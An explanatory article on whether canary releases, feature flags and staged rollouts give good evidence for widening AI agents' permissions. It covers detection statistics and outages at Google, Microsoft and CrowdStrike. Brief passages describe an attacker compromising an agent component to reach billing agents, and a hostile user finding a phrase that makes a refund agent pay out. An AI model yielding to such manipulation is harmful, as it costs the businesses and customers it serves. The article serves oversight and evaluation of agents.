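# Canary releases, feature flags and staged rollouts as evidence for widening the scope of AI agents

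## What are canary releases, feature flags, staged rollouts and agent scope?

Canary releases, feature flags and staged rollouts let a company give a change in live software to a small part of its users or traffic before everyone gets it. The practices come from websites and online services, where a company may release new code many times a day and a mistake can reach every customer at once. Companies now also use them for AI agents, which are programs that run on a language model and carry out tasks by themselves. An agent starts with a few users and narrow permissions, and the company expands both if nothing goes wrong. Whether that is a good reason to expand them depends on what a small release can detect.

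### One change to one web service

An online shop with a million customers might use a feature flag to release a rewritten checkout page. A feature flag is a switch in running software that turns a behaviour on or off for chosen users without a new release. The engineers put the new page on the servers beside the old one and add the flag at the point in the code where the two pages diverge. *Feature Toggles (aka Feature Flags)* (Hodgson, 2017) describes a small component, the toggle router, that determines whether the feature is on for the person making the request. The flag is off for everybody at first, and the engineers can change the router's settings while the service runs.

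Then they set it to 1%. The router picks 10,000 customers at random, for example by a calculation on their account numbers, and shows them the new page at every visit. This is a canary release, in which engineers deploy a change to part of a service for a limited time and compare that part with the rest before deploying the change further. The 10,000 customers are the canary, and the other 990,000, still on the old page, are the control group. *Canarying Releases*, a chapter of Google's workbook on running large services, traces the word to coal mining, where gas overcame canaries before miners because the birds are smaller and breathe faster.

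The control group matters because a shop's figures change constantly for reasons unrelated to the checkout page. Google warns against replacing the old version outright and comparing the days before and after, because a Monday release may be compared with a weekend. Two groups that shop on the same days, with the same advertising and outages, differ mainly in the page they see.

If the canary does worse than the control, the engineers switch the flag off. This return to the earlier version is called a rollback. If the canary does about as well, they raise the share. *Feature toggles*, an entry in arc42's online catalogue of software-quality methods, gives the example of 5%, then 25%, then 100%. A planned series of widening releases, each conditional on the one before, is a staged rollout. At 100% there is no control group left to compare against, so LinkedIn has an optional extra phase. *SQR*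 (Xu, Duan and Huang, 2018), an account of how the company runs its experiments, describes keeping perhaps 5% of users on the old experience, usually for more than a month, to learn whether the measured effect lasts.

A feature flag switches behaviour on or off, a canary release compares a new version with the old one, and a staged rollout sets the schedule for widening a release. A company can use any one of them without the others. Some flags are kill switches that operators keep for years to shed load in an emergency. Google's worked example of a canary uses no flag and splits traffic between two deployed versions. A company can also widen a release from 1% to 100% on a timetable without comparing anything, which is still a staged rollout of a sort but teaches the company little.

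The small group also does not have to be random. Hodgson uses the name "Champagne Brunch" for turning a feature on for chosen people, such as the company's own staff. Results from staff may not apply to customers, because staff are not a sample of customers.

Engineers can also test a change before it reaches customers by using shadow mode, in which they run the new system on real inputs but withhold its actions or send them to a harmless copy. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) places this step after offline tests and simulation and before a limited canary, with the new system logging what it would have done while the old one still acts. The withholding has to be thorough. Google gives the example of a billing system that, when sent artificial test traffic, might start contacting card companies and charging real people. Even with thorough withholding, customers never see the shadow system's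 answers, so nobody learns how they would have reacted.

### An agent and its scope

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), notes that there is no consensus on what defines an agent, but that agents commonly do some independent planning and act over several steps towards a goal that a user has set. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and cyber-security bodies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes an agent as a language model with tools, outside data, memory, planning workflows and privileges to act on other systems. Agent scope covers the tools, data and permissions an agent has, how long it may run, and what it may do without approval.

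Suppose the same online shop runs a customer-support agent that reads a complaint, looks up the order and drafts a refund. An employee checks the draft and sends the money. Some months later, the shop lets the agent issue refunds itself. The shop can widen four things separately as it moves from the first arrangement to the second.

A rollout can change who uses the agent, for example from 1% of customers to all of them. An ordinary canary changes only this, which strictly speaking doesn't change the agent's scope, since the agent may do the same things as before for more people. IMDA suggests starting with trained or experienced users.

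Widening an agent's scope can change what it can access, which IMDA calls its "action-space". The main distinctions are between sealed test environments, internal systems and outside services, and between reading data and writing it. The refund agent, for example, moves from reading orders to writing to a payment system. An agent may also be able to reach more than its list of tools suggests. In a scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate, a company adds a scheduling component to its support agent but does not isolate its agents from one another. An attacker who compromises the component can therefore reach neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds.

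Widening an agent's scope can mean letting it run longer, from a minute on one complaint to an afternoon on a backlog. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that the users who gave Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the longest runs let it work for more than forty minutes. Anthropic also found that the longest runs had shortened somewhat since mid-January 2026. One possible reason it gave was that the number of users had doubled by mid-February, bringing in more varied tasks. If that is right, run times fell because the users changed, with no change to the agent's limits. A change in users could affect run times during a rollout in the same way.

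It can also change how much the agent does without approval. The January version of IMDA's framework has four levels. MLex's *Singapore unveils updated agentic AI governance framework at ATxSummit* (2026) notes that a revised version 1.5 followed in May. At the lowest level, the agent proposes and a person directs and approves every step. At the second, the two work together and the agent needs approval at significant steps, such as before any payment. At the third, it needs approval only at critical steps or failures, such as a payment above a fixed amount. At the top level, the agent acts and a person observes, perhaps only by auditing afterwards. The refund agent starts at the lowest level. If the shop lets it pay out up to £50 without approval, it has moved to the third. People who approve fewer steps may still watch the agent closely. Digital Watch reports that experienced users of Claude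 Code shifted towards automatic approval and also interrupted the agent more often.

"We have rolled the agent out to 25%" therefore describes only a small part of the agent's scope. An agent that drafts refunds for every customer may be less risky than one that pays them out unchecked for one customer in a hundred.

### A new version, or the same version with more permissions

Two quite different changes can go through the same flag and the same 1%, 5%, 25%, 100% schedule.

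In one case, the shop installs a better language model or rewrites the agent's instructions, but leaves its permissions alone. The new version drafts refunds for 1% of complaints, the old version drafts the rest, and employees check both. This is similar to the checkout page example. Both versions do the same job under the same supervision, so the shop can compare how often employees correct each version's drafts and attribute any difference to the version.

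In the other case the agent stays as it is and the employee's check goes away. The drafts should be about as good as they were, and comparing their quality across the two groups would miss the point. What has changed is the fate of a bad draft. An employee used to stop it, and now the money leaves. The months of drafting produced a record of agent and employee together, and unless the company logged every correction, it cannot tell how much of the clean record belonged to the employee. (How far success with few permissions predicts success with more is a large question in its own right.)

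Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, formally defines an agent's configuration as its model, prompt and policy, memory, tools, coordination logic and governance constraints. Under this definition, widening an agent's permissions changes its configuration even if the model stays the same. Lonkar's rule requires a fresh test of any changed configuration, on data that played no part in producing it. The company must also freeze the agent before the test begins, which is awkward for agents that rewrite their own memory as they work. The proposal rests on statistics and simulation, and Lonkar says he has not validated it on a real agent. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), a survey of agents that look after computer systems, gives a compatible practical rule that promotion should depend on the authority an agent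 has already exercised, whatever its model is capable of.

In practice the two cases overlap. To issue refunds, the agent needs a refund tool, whose description becomes part of the agent's instructions, so the version changes along with the permission. If refunds then go wrong, the shop will not know which change caused the problem unless it introduced them one at a time.

### Limiting harm and supplying evidence

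A staged rollout can limit the harm of a bad change and provide evidence about whether the change is bad, but the stage sizes that suit one purpose are wrong for the other.

Sending only a small share of traffic to a new release limits the harm it can do. In Google's example, a faulty release fails 20% of the requests it receives, but if it receives only 5% of traffic, the service as a whole fails 1% of requests. This limit applies to any fault whose damage grows with traffic, even if engineers didn't anticipate the fault and are still working out what is wrong. IMDA recommends gradual rollout "to control the amount of risk exposure", because companies cannot test every outcome beforehand.

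A percentage cap limits harm less for agents than for web pages. Google notes in a footnote that its calculation covers availability and leaves out incidents such as a data leak, where one failure may be enough to cause serious harm. A checkout page shown to 1% of customers can usually hurt only those customers, but a support agent with write access to the whole payment system can hurt anyone with an account, even if it serves only 1% of customers. To keep the harm within that 1%, the shop also has to narrow the agent's permissions. Rollback is weaker for agents too, because, as Lonkar points out, restoring the old configuration does not reverse what the agent has already done outside the system, such as paying money to a stranger.

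Small rollout stages provide weak evidence about a new version. LinkedIn's engineers write that their early stages are "for risk mitigation and not for decision-making". When a share *q* of the traffic gets the new version and the rest is the control, the variance of the measured difference between the groups is proportional to 1/(*q*(1 − *q*)). That quantity is smallest, at 4, when *q* is one half. At 1% it is about 101, some 25 times larger, so the margin of error is about five times as wide as in an even split of the same traffic. At 5% it is still more than twice as wide. The smaller group limits the precision of the comparison, however large the control group is.

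Xu and colleagues found that for almost all of LinkedIn's measures, the benefit of running a stage longer fell sharply after a week. In their example, a change reduces revenue by 1%. Two weeks with 10% of users are not enough to detect the loss, but two days with 50% are. The total loss is also smaller at 50%, because half of users for two days is less exposure than 10% for fourteen. A small, slow stage can therefore lose more revenue than a large, quick one and leave the company knowing less. LinkedIn can use large stages because the harm is a slightly worse web page, but few shops would want to test unchecked refunds on half their customers.

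A small canary is still a useful test. Google says a modest population is enough to catch critical conditions, and it recommends judging the first small stage on the clearest signals, such as crashes and failed requests. Suppose the shop gets 100,000 complaints a month and one in twenty leads to a refund. A 1% canary then handles 50 refunds a month, which is enough to expose an agent that pays everyone who asks. But an agent that pays the wrong person once in 500 refunds will probably not make that mistake during the month, and if it does, the payment system will record an ordinary successful transfer.

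Official and commercial guidance differs on how much evidence these stages should provide. Amazon Web Services' *AGENTOPS03-BP02 Implement CI/CD pipelines tailored to agentic system deployment (AgentOps)* relies on behavioural tests before release, and blocks versions that miss its thresholds for accuracy and invented answers. It uses the canary to limit the harm from problems the tests miss. The Australian Signals Directorate wants continuous evaluation during a phased deployment to decide when an agent's scope should grow. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* goes further and would let an agent act on its own, within bounds, only after repeated shadow and canary evidence. Repetition gives a larger sample, but it doesn't show how the agent performs unsupervised if an employee was still checking the refunds every time.

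## What does a passed canary show about ordinary software?

A new version passes its canary when it does no worse than the old one on the few things engineers measure, for the traffic it receives and the time they watch. For a checkout page, that is often enough to continue the release. Google and Microsoft have both published how they decide whether a canary has passed, and Microsoft has also published how often its decisions were wrong. Two large outages, at CrowdStrike in 2024 and Google Cloud in 2025, came from faults that had been in live software for weeks or months after a staged release revealed no problem.

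### How engineers set up the comparison

Google tries releases on real customers because its test environments never match the live service exactly and its tests never cover every case. When engineers choose how much traffic a canary gets and for how long, they have to balance releasing often against learning enough from each release. A team that releases every day can't watch each release for a week. Google strongly advises against running two canaries at once, because one can contaminate the other's figures, so a team that releases twenty times a day has even less time for each. But engineers learn very little about a service with many functions from a canary that ends after a handful of queries. Performance faults typically appear only under heavy load, so a checkout page that fails at lunchtime can pass at four in the morning. Where one job takes hours, as in video encoding, the canary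 has to last at least as long as one job.

The canary's size also depends on how many failures the service can tolerate. Suppose the shop promises to answer 99.9% of requests and actually answers 99.95%. It could permanently send 0.05% of its traffic to a release that fails every request and still keep its promise. (Google makes the general point in a footnote; the numbers here are illustrative.) That canary is very safe, but on a small site it might handle only a few checkouts a day.

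The engineers then have to look at the canary's figures separately. In Google's example of a faulty release on 5% of traffic, a graph of the whole service shows only about 1% errors, which might look like normal variation. Split by version, the same data show 20% errors for the canary and almost none for the old version. The measurement period matters too, because if a canary runs for 30 minutes and the engineers judge it on errors per hour, they will count errors from before it started. Even after the split, a data leak may not appear on the error graph, because a request can count as successful when the page shows one customer another customer's address.

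Google recommends using at most perhaps a dozen metrics, ranked by how well they indicate problems that users would notice. For a web service, the best are usually error codes and response times. Processor use is a worse metric because it can rise without affecting users, and operators who get false alarms start to ignore the canary or switch it off. Error codes can also be ambiguous. A "page not found" error can mean that the server has lost a page or that somebody posted a broken link on a popular forum, so Google often leaves that family of codes out of the comparison and checks separately that particular pages still load.

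Spinnaker's *Best practices for configuring canary*, guidance for an open-source release tool, advises against comparing the canary with the servers already in production, because those servers may have been running for days with warm caches and the canary has just started. It recommends using a fresh copy of the old version as the baseline, started at the same moment with the same size and the same traffic. This makes the comparison less precise. If the canary handles *n* requests and the baseline is the whole of a large service, the variance of the measured difference is roughly σ²/*n*, where σ² is the variance of a single request, because the baseline adds almost no noise. With a fresh baseline of only *n* requests, the variance is 2σ²/*n*, so the margin of error is about 1.4 times as wide. However, the difference between the groups is much more likely to come from the new version.

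Engineers used to judge a canary by looking through logs and graphs, SiliconANGLE (2018) reported when Kayenta, Spinnaker's statistical tool, came out. Kayenta produces a score instead. Spinnaker's suggested starting points are three runs of an hour each, with at least 50 data points per metric, a pass mark of 95 and immediate failure below 75. The score can hide a failure, because a group of metrics passes when one fails and the rest pass, unless engineers have marked the failing metric as critical.

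### Google's automatic verdicts

*Canary Analysis Service* (Davidovič and Beyer, 2018) describes the system that evaluated hundreds of thousands of changes a day at Google. A separate rollout tool puts the change on some servers, then gives the service the canary, control and period to compare. The service needs at least five minutes of data. Each of its checks applies a statistical test to one metric, for example whether the canary's crash rate is significantly higher than the control's. The service returns PASS or FAIL, or NONE if it could not get the data. One failed check fails the change, which is stricter than Spinnaker's grouped score. The developers left out any confidence score because every rollout tool would then have needed its own rule for acting on it.

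Each verdict answers the question "Is the canary meaningfully worse?", and Davidovič and Beyer say the service does not try to establish absolute health. If the old checkout page charges one customer in a thousand twice and the new one does the same, the new one passes. Canary and control can also get worse together, for instance when the canary overloads a database that both use. The workbook therefore recommends checking against fixed targets as well.

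Davidovič and Beyer list another known issue with relative comparison. A test such as "this metric rose by no more than 5%" behaves very badly when the metric is normally zero. They add that this has had little practical effect at Google, which is plausible for error rates and response times. But a count of leaked records should be zero on nearly every day, so the problem would apply to it.

The service can also stop flagging a dangerous anomaly if a team keeps retrying. When a team hasn't set its own thresholds, the service infers what is normal from past releases. It keeps a tally of passes and failures for every statistical test, giving more weight to recent and similar cases. If the share of passes falls below a minimum, the service predicts that the test will fail and no longer counts that failure against the release. This assumes that bad behaviour is rare, so anything that happens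 at every release is probably a quirk of the system.

Some adjustment of this kind is necessary. A new version might take twice as long per request because it does a much better job, and the service would flag it until enough of its results were on record. But repeated attempts can also get a harmful change through. Take a simplified version with no weighting, in which the check can fail a release only while at least 80% of past attempts have passed. If the record starts with ten passes, three failed attempts lower the share to 10 out of 13, or 77%, and the fourth attempt passes although nobody has fixed anything. Davidovič and Beyer expect the risk to shrink as users come to trust the system and investigate failures before they retry. They also report incidents in which users disregarded a failure and pushed a broken release. Anyone relying on a pass therefore needs to know how many attempts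 came before it.

Nobody at Google seems to have known what share of bad releases the service catches. Davidovič and Beyer write that it has likely prevented hundreds of outages serious enough for a formal write-up, and that groups who don't use it have noticeably more of them. Those groups may differ in other ways, such as how careful they are. The team considered an experiment in which it would deliberately ignore some failed verdicts, but expected the size of outages to vary too much for a clear answer. Instead, it read the write-ups of large outages and looked for ones that the service could have prevented but didn't. This method finds missing features but leaves out bad releases that caused no large outage.

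### Microsoft's measured results

*Gandalf* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) does give rates, for a system of the same name that monitors releases in Microsoft's Azure cloud. Azure's releases go through a test stage, a canary and a pilot before they reach customers region by region. The system's task is harder than comparing two groups, because more than 300 deployments take place on an ordinary day and about 45% of server clusters receive several in one day. When machines start to fail, it is hard to tell which release, if any, is responsible.

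Gandalf sorts error messages into types, forecasts the hourly count of each type from the previous 30 days, and flags any count more than four standard deviations from the forecast. It then looks for the update responsible. A fault on a machine counts as a vote to blame every component updated there shortly before and as a veto on blaming every component updated there shortly after. Faults soon after an update count more, with weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1 for windows of one hour, one day, three days and the whole time since the update. Normally, at least 80% of the affected machines must also have received the update. Finally, a classifier that Microsoft trained on past cases decides whether to stop the rollout, based on the number of clusters, machines and customers affected.

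The system does this in two layers. The fast layer analyzes the hour before and the hour after each update and decides in about five minutes. The slow layer analyzes 30 days and takes about three hours. Li and colleagues say that most catastrophic problems appear within the first hour, which supports the short canaries that most companies run. But they also describe a network software update whose fault a three-hour canary would not have caught. An upgrade script had missed one revision of the hardware, and operating systems crashed 24 to 72 hours after the update.

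For software on the machines that host customers, Gandalf caught 155 critical failures between January and November 2018 (the paper calls this an eight-month window). It stopped 99.2% of the rollouts it suspected before they reached production. Precision, the share of alarms that were real, was 92.4%, so about one alarm in thirteen was false. Recall, the share of real problems caught, was 100%, but Li and colleagues define this as no bad rollout causing a high-impact outage. A faulty release that got through and caused minor problems for a few customers would not count as a miss.

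Gandalf monitored more than 1,200 regional deployments of services that handle customers' requests, such as creating a virtual machine. It raised 39 incidents, 2 of them false alarms, and approved everything else, missing 2 real problems. It caught 37 of 39 real problems, which is a recall of about 95% on the usual definition, but the paper gives 99.8%. That figure matches the share of approved deployments that turned out fine, roughly 1,159 of 1,161 if each incident concerned one deployment.

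About 39 of the 1,200 deployments were bad, or 3.3%. Of the 1,161 that Gandalf approved, 2 were bad, or 0.17%. A pass therefore lowered the chance that a deployment was bad by a factor of about nineteen. That is a large effect, and few practices in software engineering have a comparable figure, but the evidence comes mostly from Microsoft staff assessing their own system.

A fault counts as missed only if people later saw trouble and traced it to the release, so any fault nobody noticed is in the data as a correct approval. The two known misses came from poor records. In one case the logs were incomplete, and in the other the faulty component reported only generic timeouts. Li and colleagues also describe an update that deleted an important folder but caused no immediate fault. Failures appeared only after a customer updated an operating system that used the folder, and Gandalf attributed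 them to the customer's update.

The system also relied heavily on engineers' judgment. Developers can tell it which kinds of error matter most for their component. When Li and colleagues repeated the decisions from early 2019 without the weights that developers had set for new kinds of error, recall fell by 73.2%. Engineers could also overrule the system. In one case, a team insisted that some failures had nothing to do with its update, and the release manager bypassed the stop. After the system stopped the update again in the pilot regions, the team investigated and found that its update was at fault.

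### Two outages after clean releases

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs deep inside customers' Windows computers. It released new program code to its own machines first, then to early adopters, then to everybody. But it released new detection rules, which are data files that the program reads, quickly and without stages. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) lists a gradual rollout of the rules, starting with a canary, among the remedies the company planned after the incident.

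In February 2024 CrowdStrike released code for a new type of rule with 21 fields, but the code supplied only 20 values to compare them with. According to the company's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the mismatch got past the build checks, 12 automated test cases, a stress test and the first rules in live use because in all of them the 21st field held a wildcard, which matches anything, so the program never tried to read the missing value. On 19 July a new rule put a real criterion in the 21st field. The program read past the end of its list and Windows crashed.

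CrowdStrike had released four rules of this type in March and April, and all four "performed as expected". The preliminary review lists those successes among the reasons for releasing the July rules. But they were no evidence about this fault, because their exposure to it was zero. Exposure is the number of runs in which a given failure could have occurred, not the number of computers that loaded the rules. A canary of the July rules would very probably have caught the fault, since machines crashed as soon as the program next applied the rules.

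The faulty code behind Google Cloud's outage of 12 June 2025 had passed a staged rollout. Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a customer's status page, reproduces Google's incident report in full. On 29 May Google added a feature to Service Control, the program that checks whether each request to its cloud is within the customer's limits. The code went out region by region without trouble, because only a certain kind of policy change could trigger the fault and none was made during the rollout. Two weeks later somebody entered a policy with blank fields, and Google's systems copied it worldwide within seconds. Service Control crashed in every region when it read the blanks.

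Google and CrowdStrike each released a program in stages but then sent out, everywhere at once, the data that made its faulty part run. In its own workbook, Google treats new data and configuration as changes that deserve a canary, and the service that Davidovič and Beyer describe accepted both. After its outage, Google promised to spread such data gradually, with time to detect problems. CrowdStrike now releases each rule to progressively larger groups of machines.

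Google also says that a feature flag would have let it catch the fault in staging, since the feature would have started with internal projects. But someone would still have had to give the feature a policy with blank fields while only those projects had it on. Otherwise, the flag could have reached 100% without a failure, as the code did. If the bad policy had instead arrived while the flag was on in two regions, only those two would have crashed.

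### When a pass is informative

A passed canary is the strongest evidence when it has handled many similar requests. Google notes that the more alike the requests are, the less traffic a canary needs. Ten thousand customers at a checkout mostly do the same few things, so a fault in any of those things gets thousands of chances to appear. Both outages needed an input that had not yet occurred, so more traffic of other kinds would not have exposed the fault. Artificial traffic helps only partly, because it exercises much of the code but few of the states that a live system gets into. Engineers can instead create the missing input deliberately, as CrowdStrike now does by testing every field of every rule type with a real criterion. This is harder for a customer-support agent, because nobody can list all the ways complaints vary.

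Errors also have to appear quickly and be easy to detect. A crashed server or a failed request leaves a record within seconds, even if nobody complains. Gandalf has missed faults that were poorly recorded, and it has a slow layer because some faults take days to appear.

The control has to be stable and separate from the canary, which is difficult even for websites. Google gives the example of a customer whose first request goes to the canary and second to the control. The canary's response may change the customer's next request, and so change how the control behaves. Two versions of a support agent that write notes into the same customer records would keep influencing each other. The people monitoring a release also need some separation from the system they are watching. The June 2025 outage took down Google's public status service, which delayed its first report by about an hour, and some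 customers lost their own monitoring because it ran on Google Cloud.

The company must also be able to undo the effects, and repairing the damage can take much longer than withdrawing the release. CrowdStrike withdrew its bad file after 78 minutes, but as of 29 July, ten days later, its count of working Windows sensors was still about 1% below the earlier level. Google switched off the faulty code everywhere within 40 minutes, but its largest regions took up to two hours and 40 minutes to recover because all the restarting programs hit the same database at once. A company that can undo the effects can put more customers in the canary and keep them there longer. This gives it enough observations for a pass to be meaningful evidence, though it doesn't make any single observation more accurate.

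## How rare a failure can a small canary reveal?

Suppose a large retailer's support agent handles 200,000 tasks a day, and the company sends 1% of them to a new version. Within a day, the canary will almost certainly reveal a failure that happens once in 300 tasks. It will probably miss one that happens once in 50,000, even if it runs for a week. Both results depend mainly on the number of runs, so the company can work them out before the release.

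### The chance of seeing one failure

Let *p* be the chance that a single run fails in some particular way. The run avoids that failure with probability 1 − *p*. If *n* runs are independent, the chances multiply, and all of them avoid it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance that at least one run fails is what remains:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Butler and Finelli apply this formula to aircraft-control software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. When *p* is small, the result is very close to 1 − e⁻ⁿᵖ, so it depends almost entirely on *np*, the expected number of failures. The count *n* should include only tasks in which the failure could occur. If only refunds can go wrong in a given way, the company should count only refunds.

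The retailer's 1% canary handles 2,000 tasks a day. A failure that occurs in 1 task of 50,000 would appear an average of 0.04 times a day, so the chance of seeing at least one is about 4% in a day and 24% in a week. Reaching a 95% chance takes about 150,000 tasks, or 75 days. More common failures are more likely to appear on the first day, with a chance of 86% for a 1-in-1,000 failure and 18% for a 1-in-10,000 failure.

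Now suppose the company doesn't want to wait 75 days, and spends one day at each stage instead.

| Stage (one day each) | Tasks that day | Tasks so far | Chance of having seen the 1-in-50,000 failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2,000 | 2,000 | 4% |
| 5% | 10,000 | 12,000 | 21% |
| 25% | 50,000 | 62,000 | 71% |
| 100% | 200,000 | 262,000 | 99.5% |

Most of the chance of detecting the failure comes at the 25% stage, when a quarter of customers already have the new version. There is a 29% chance that the failure goes undetected in all three limited stages and the new version reaches everybody. The failure then happens about four times a day.

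On average, the first failure appears after 50,000 tasks, which takes 25 days at 1% release and six hours at full release. A small canary doesn't reduce the number of tasks needed to find a failure this rare, but it gives the company more time to react, because at 1% the next failure is also about 25 days away on average.

### What a clean record rules out

The company usually doesn't know *p*, but it can estimate how high *p* could be after *n* runs with no failures. One way is to find the failure rate at which *n* runs without a failure would have only a 5% chance of happening. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives *np* ≈ 3 when *p* is small, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So zero failures in *n* runs puts the rate below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. For 99% confidence, the bound is about 4.6/*n*.

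A clean first day at 1% therefore puts the rate below 3 in 2,000, or 1 in 667. At full traffic, that would still allow 300 failures a day. If the canary's share of traffic is *q* and it stays clean for *D* days, the bound on failures per day at full release is 3/(*qD*), regardless of total traffic. A company with ten times the traffic would get a tighter bound on the rate but the same bound on daily failures. A clean week at 5% lowers the daily bound to about nine failures.

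As *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) explains, 95% confidence means that if the true failure rate were above the bound, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 5%. People often misread it as a 95% probability that the rate is below the bound. That is a Bayesian claim, and anyone making it has to say how probable they thought the various rates were before the canary began.

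### When the old version fails too

A company can act on a single failure if the failure should never happen, such as a payment to a stranger. But many failures also occur under the old version, so one more proves little, and engineers have to compare the two versions' failure rates.

Suppose the old version misreads a complaint once in 10,000 tasks and the new version does so twice. At full traffic that is 40 mistakes a day instead of 20. The usual formula for the runs needed in each group is roughly

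(1.96 + 0.84)² × (*p*₁ + *p*₂) / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

where 1.96 comes from a two-sided test with a 5% false-alarm rate, and 0.84 from wanting an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The answer is about 235,000 runs in each group. In that many runs the old version fails about 24 times and the new one about 47. The two counts need to be this large because both fluctuate by chance.

At 2,000 tasks a day, a small canary and an equal-sized baseline need about 118 days to collect enough tasks for the comparison. An even split of all the traffic needs less than two and a half days. Using all of the old version's traffic as the control would shorten the canary's test, but it would still take well over a month.

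GitLab, a software company, tells staff planning an experiment to define the size and direction of the change they expect and to choose between a one-tailed and a two-tailed test. The choice affects how many runs are needed. If the retailer cares only whether the new version is worse, a one-tailed test needs about 185,000 runs per group. Choosing a one-tailed test after seeing the results would make the evidence look stronger than it is.

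Looking at the results every day causes a similar problem. With five evenly spaced looks, a test with a nominal 5% false-alarm rate gives a false alarm about 14% of the time. Lonkar warns against repeatedly inspecting a confidence interval designed for one look, and recommends either statistical methods built for repeated looks or fixed operational limits. A rule to stop at the first payment to a stranger is one such limit, and the company can check it every minute without raising the false-alarm rate.

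### Runs that resemble one another

The figures so far are calculated as if each task's outcome were independent of the others. In a real canary, one customer may send the agent twenty tasks about the same account, and if the agent handles one correctly, it will probably handle the others correctly too.

The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the share of the variation in outcomes that comes from differences between customers. If each customer sends *m* tasks, the effective sample size is the number of tasks divided by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ. If 100 customers send 20 tasks each and ρ is 0.2, the divisor is 4.8, and 2,000 tasks count as about 417. The 3/*n* rule then gives an upper bound on the failure rate of about 1 in 139 instead of 1 in 667. This is a rough guide, since the divisor describes the spread of an average, and nobody can estimate ρ for a failure that hasn't happened yet. The company could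 use the value for a more common mistake.

*AgentS4D* (2026), a safety benchmark for agents that work in a user's workspace, has the same difficulty because many of its test cases share an original task. It calculates a margin of error by resampling whole tasks 5,000 times, drawing 76 tasks each time and including every case from each one. A company could resample customers in the same way. But this only works once there are some failures, because resampling a record with none gives a failure rate of zero every time.

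A record with a few failures can be more reassuring than a clean one. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) derives cautious bounds for an assessor who doubts that the tests are independent, and finds that failures can let confidence in a bound grow towards certainty. A plausible explanation is that if every test passes, the tests might all have been near-copies of one another, while scattered failures show that they were not.

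Correlation weakens a canary most when a failure depends on who the customer is. Suppose the retailer has 10,000 customers who each send 20 tasks a day, and the agent gets one task in ten wrong for two of them, whose accounts use an unusual currency. That makes four failures a day, or 1 task in 50,000, as before. But a 1% canary of 100 customers has only a 2% chance of including either account. If the feature flag keeps the same 100 customers in the canary, the chance is still 2% after 75 days. Even a 25% stage has a 56% chance of missing both accounts.

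If the company chose a new 1% of customers every day, without repeats, the canary would cover three quarters of them in 75 days and have about a 94% chance of including at least one of the two accounts. But customers who move between versions make the comparison with the control group less clean. If the company knows which kinds of account are unusual, it could instead make sure the canary includes some of them.

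### When the count has to start again

The 3/*n* bound applies to one agent doing one mix of tasks with one set of permissions. Butler and Finelli point out that their formula holds only if the chance of failure is the same on every input. If that chance changes over time, they write, the analysis becomes even harder because testers have to estimate a series of rates.

Agents change more easily than most software. A supplier may update the language model, an engineer may edit the instructions, or the agent may add to its own memory. Lonkar's rule that any changed configuration needs a fresh test covers all three. A repair also restarts the count. If engineers find a fault on day 40 and fix it, the 80,000 tasks before the fix were runs of a different agent. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, note that there is no limit to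 how much worse a bad fix can make software. The only way they see to become confident in a fix is to run the software for a long time without a failure caused by the fix.

An agent's failure rate depends on the mix of tasks as well as on the agent. Littlewood and Strigini argue that a program's reliability is specific to its environment; the same operating system, for example, is much more reliable at some sites than at others. They knew of no way to test a program in one environment and predict how reliable it would be in another. So a canary run in a quiet February bounds the failure rate for February's complaints, but that bound may not hold in December, when there may be many more lost parcels and angry customers.

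Exposure also depends on the agent's permissions. While an employee checks every refund, the agent can't pay the wrong person by itself, so its months of drafting refunds don't count towards *n*.

Hostile users are probably the hardest case for a canary. Thieves have little reason to look for weaknesses in a version that only 1% of customers can use, and the company may have chosen trusted customers for the canary anyway. Attacks also have no steady rate that a company could estimate from ordinary traffic. Once somebody finds a sentence that makes the agent pay out, he can send it a thousand times in an afternoon and share it with others. A canary of 150,000 tasks from honest users gives no upper bound on how often this will happen. The company can create the exposure itself by paying people to attack the agent, much as CrowdStrike now tests every field of its rules, but this only covers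 attacks the testers think of.

### How much confidence early operation buys

Researchers worked out the limits of evidence from failure-free operation long before companies deployed agents. Butler and Finelli considered flight software that is allowed a failure probability of only 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour mission. Even with ten copies running continuously, the expected wait for the first failure is about 114,000 years. Fixing faults during the test doesn't make it practical. In one program they analyzed, removing the last fault needed to reach the target would alone take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini explain that faults causing frequent failures tend to be found early. The remaining faults rarely cause failures, so each one takes longer to find, and fixing it improves the software less. They cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error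 only about once in 5,000 years of running.

A company can test an agent faster by running many copies at once, but someone still has to check the results. Butler and Finelli note that deciding whether an answer is correct often takes testers longer than the program took to produce it. At a minute each, checking the 150,000 tasks in the retailer example would take 2,500 hours.

Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, accept these limits and defend gradual widening with a more modest claim than safety over a system's whole life. They calculate how likely a system that has had no mishaps so far is to get through a stated further amount of operation without one. If that probability is high enough, the developer operates the system for that much longer and repeats the calculation with the new evidence. Their main example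 is self-driving vehicles, for which driving enough miles to demonstrate safety directly is impractical.

Early operation without failures helps because it quickly makes the worst failure rates unlikely. Strigini (2025), in slides for a workshop, supposes that an assessor is 90% sure a system fails once in ten million missions and sees a 10% chance that it fails once in a hundred. The overall risk is then about 1 in 1,000 per mission, almost all of it from the 10% chance. But a system that fails once in a hundred missions would very rarely complete 500 without failing, so after 500 clean missions the estimate falls to about 1 in 135,000. If the worse rate were 1 in 10,000, the same 500 missions would change the estimate very little.

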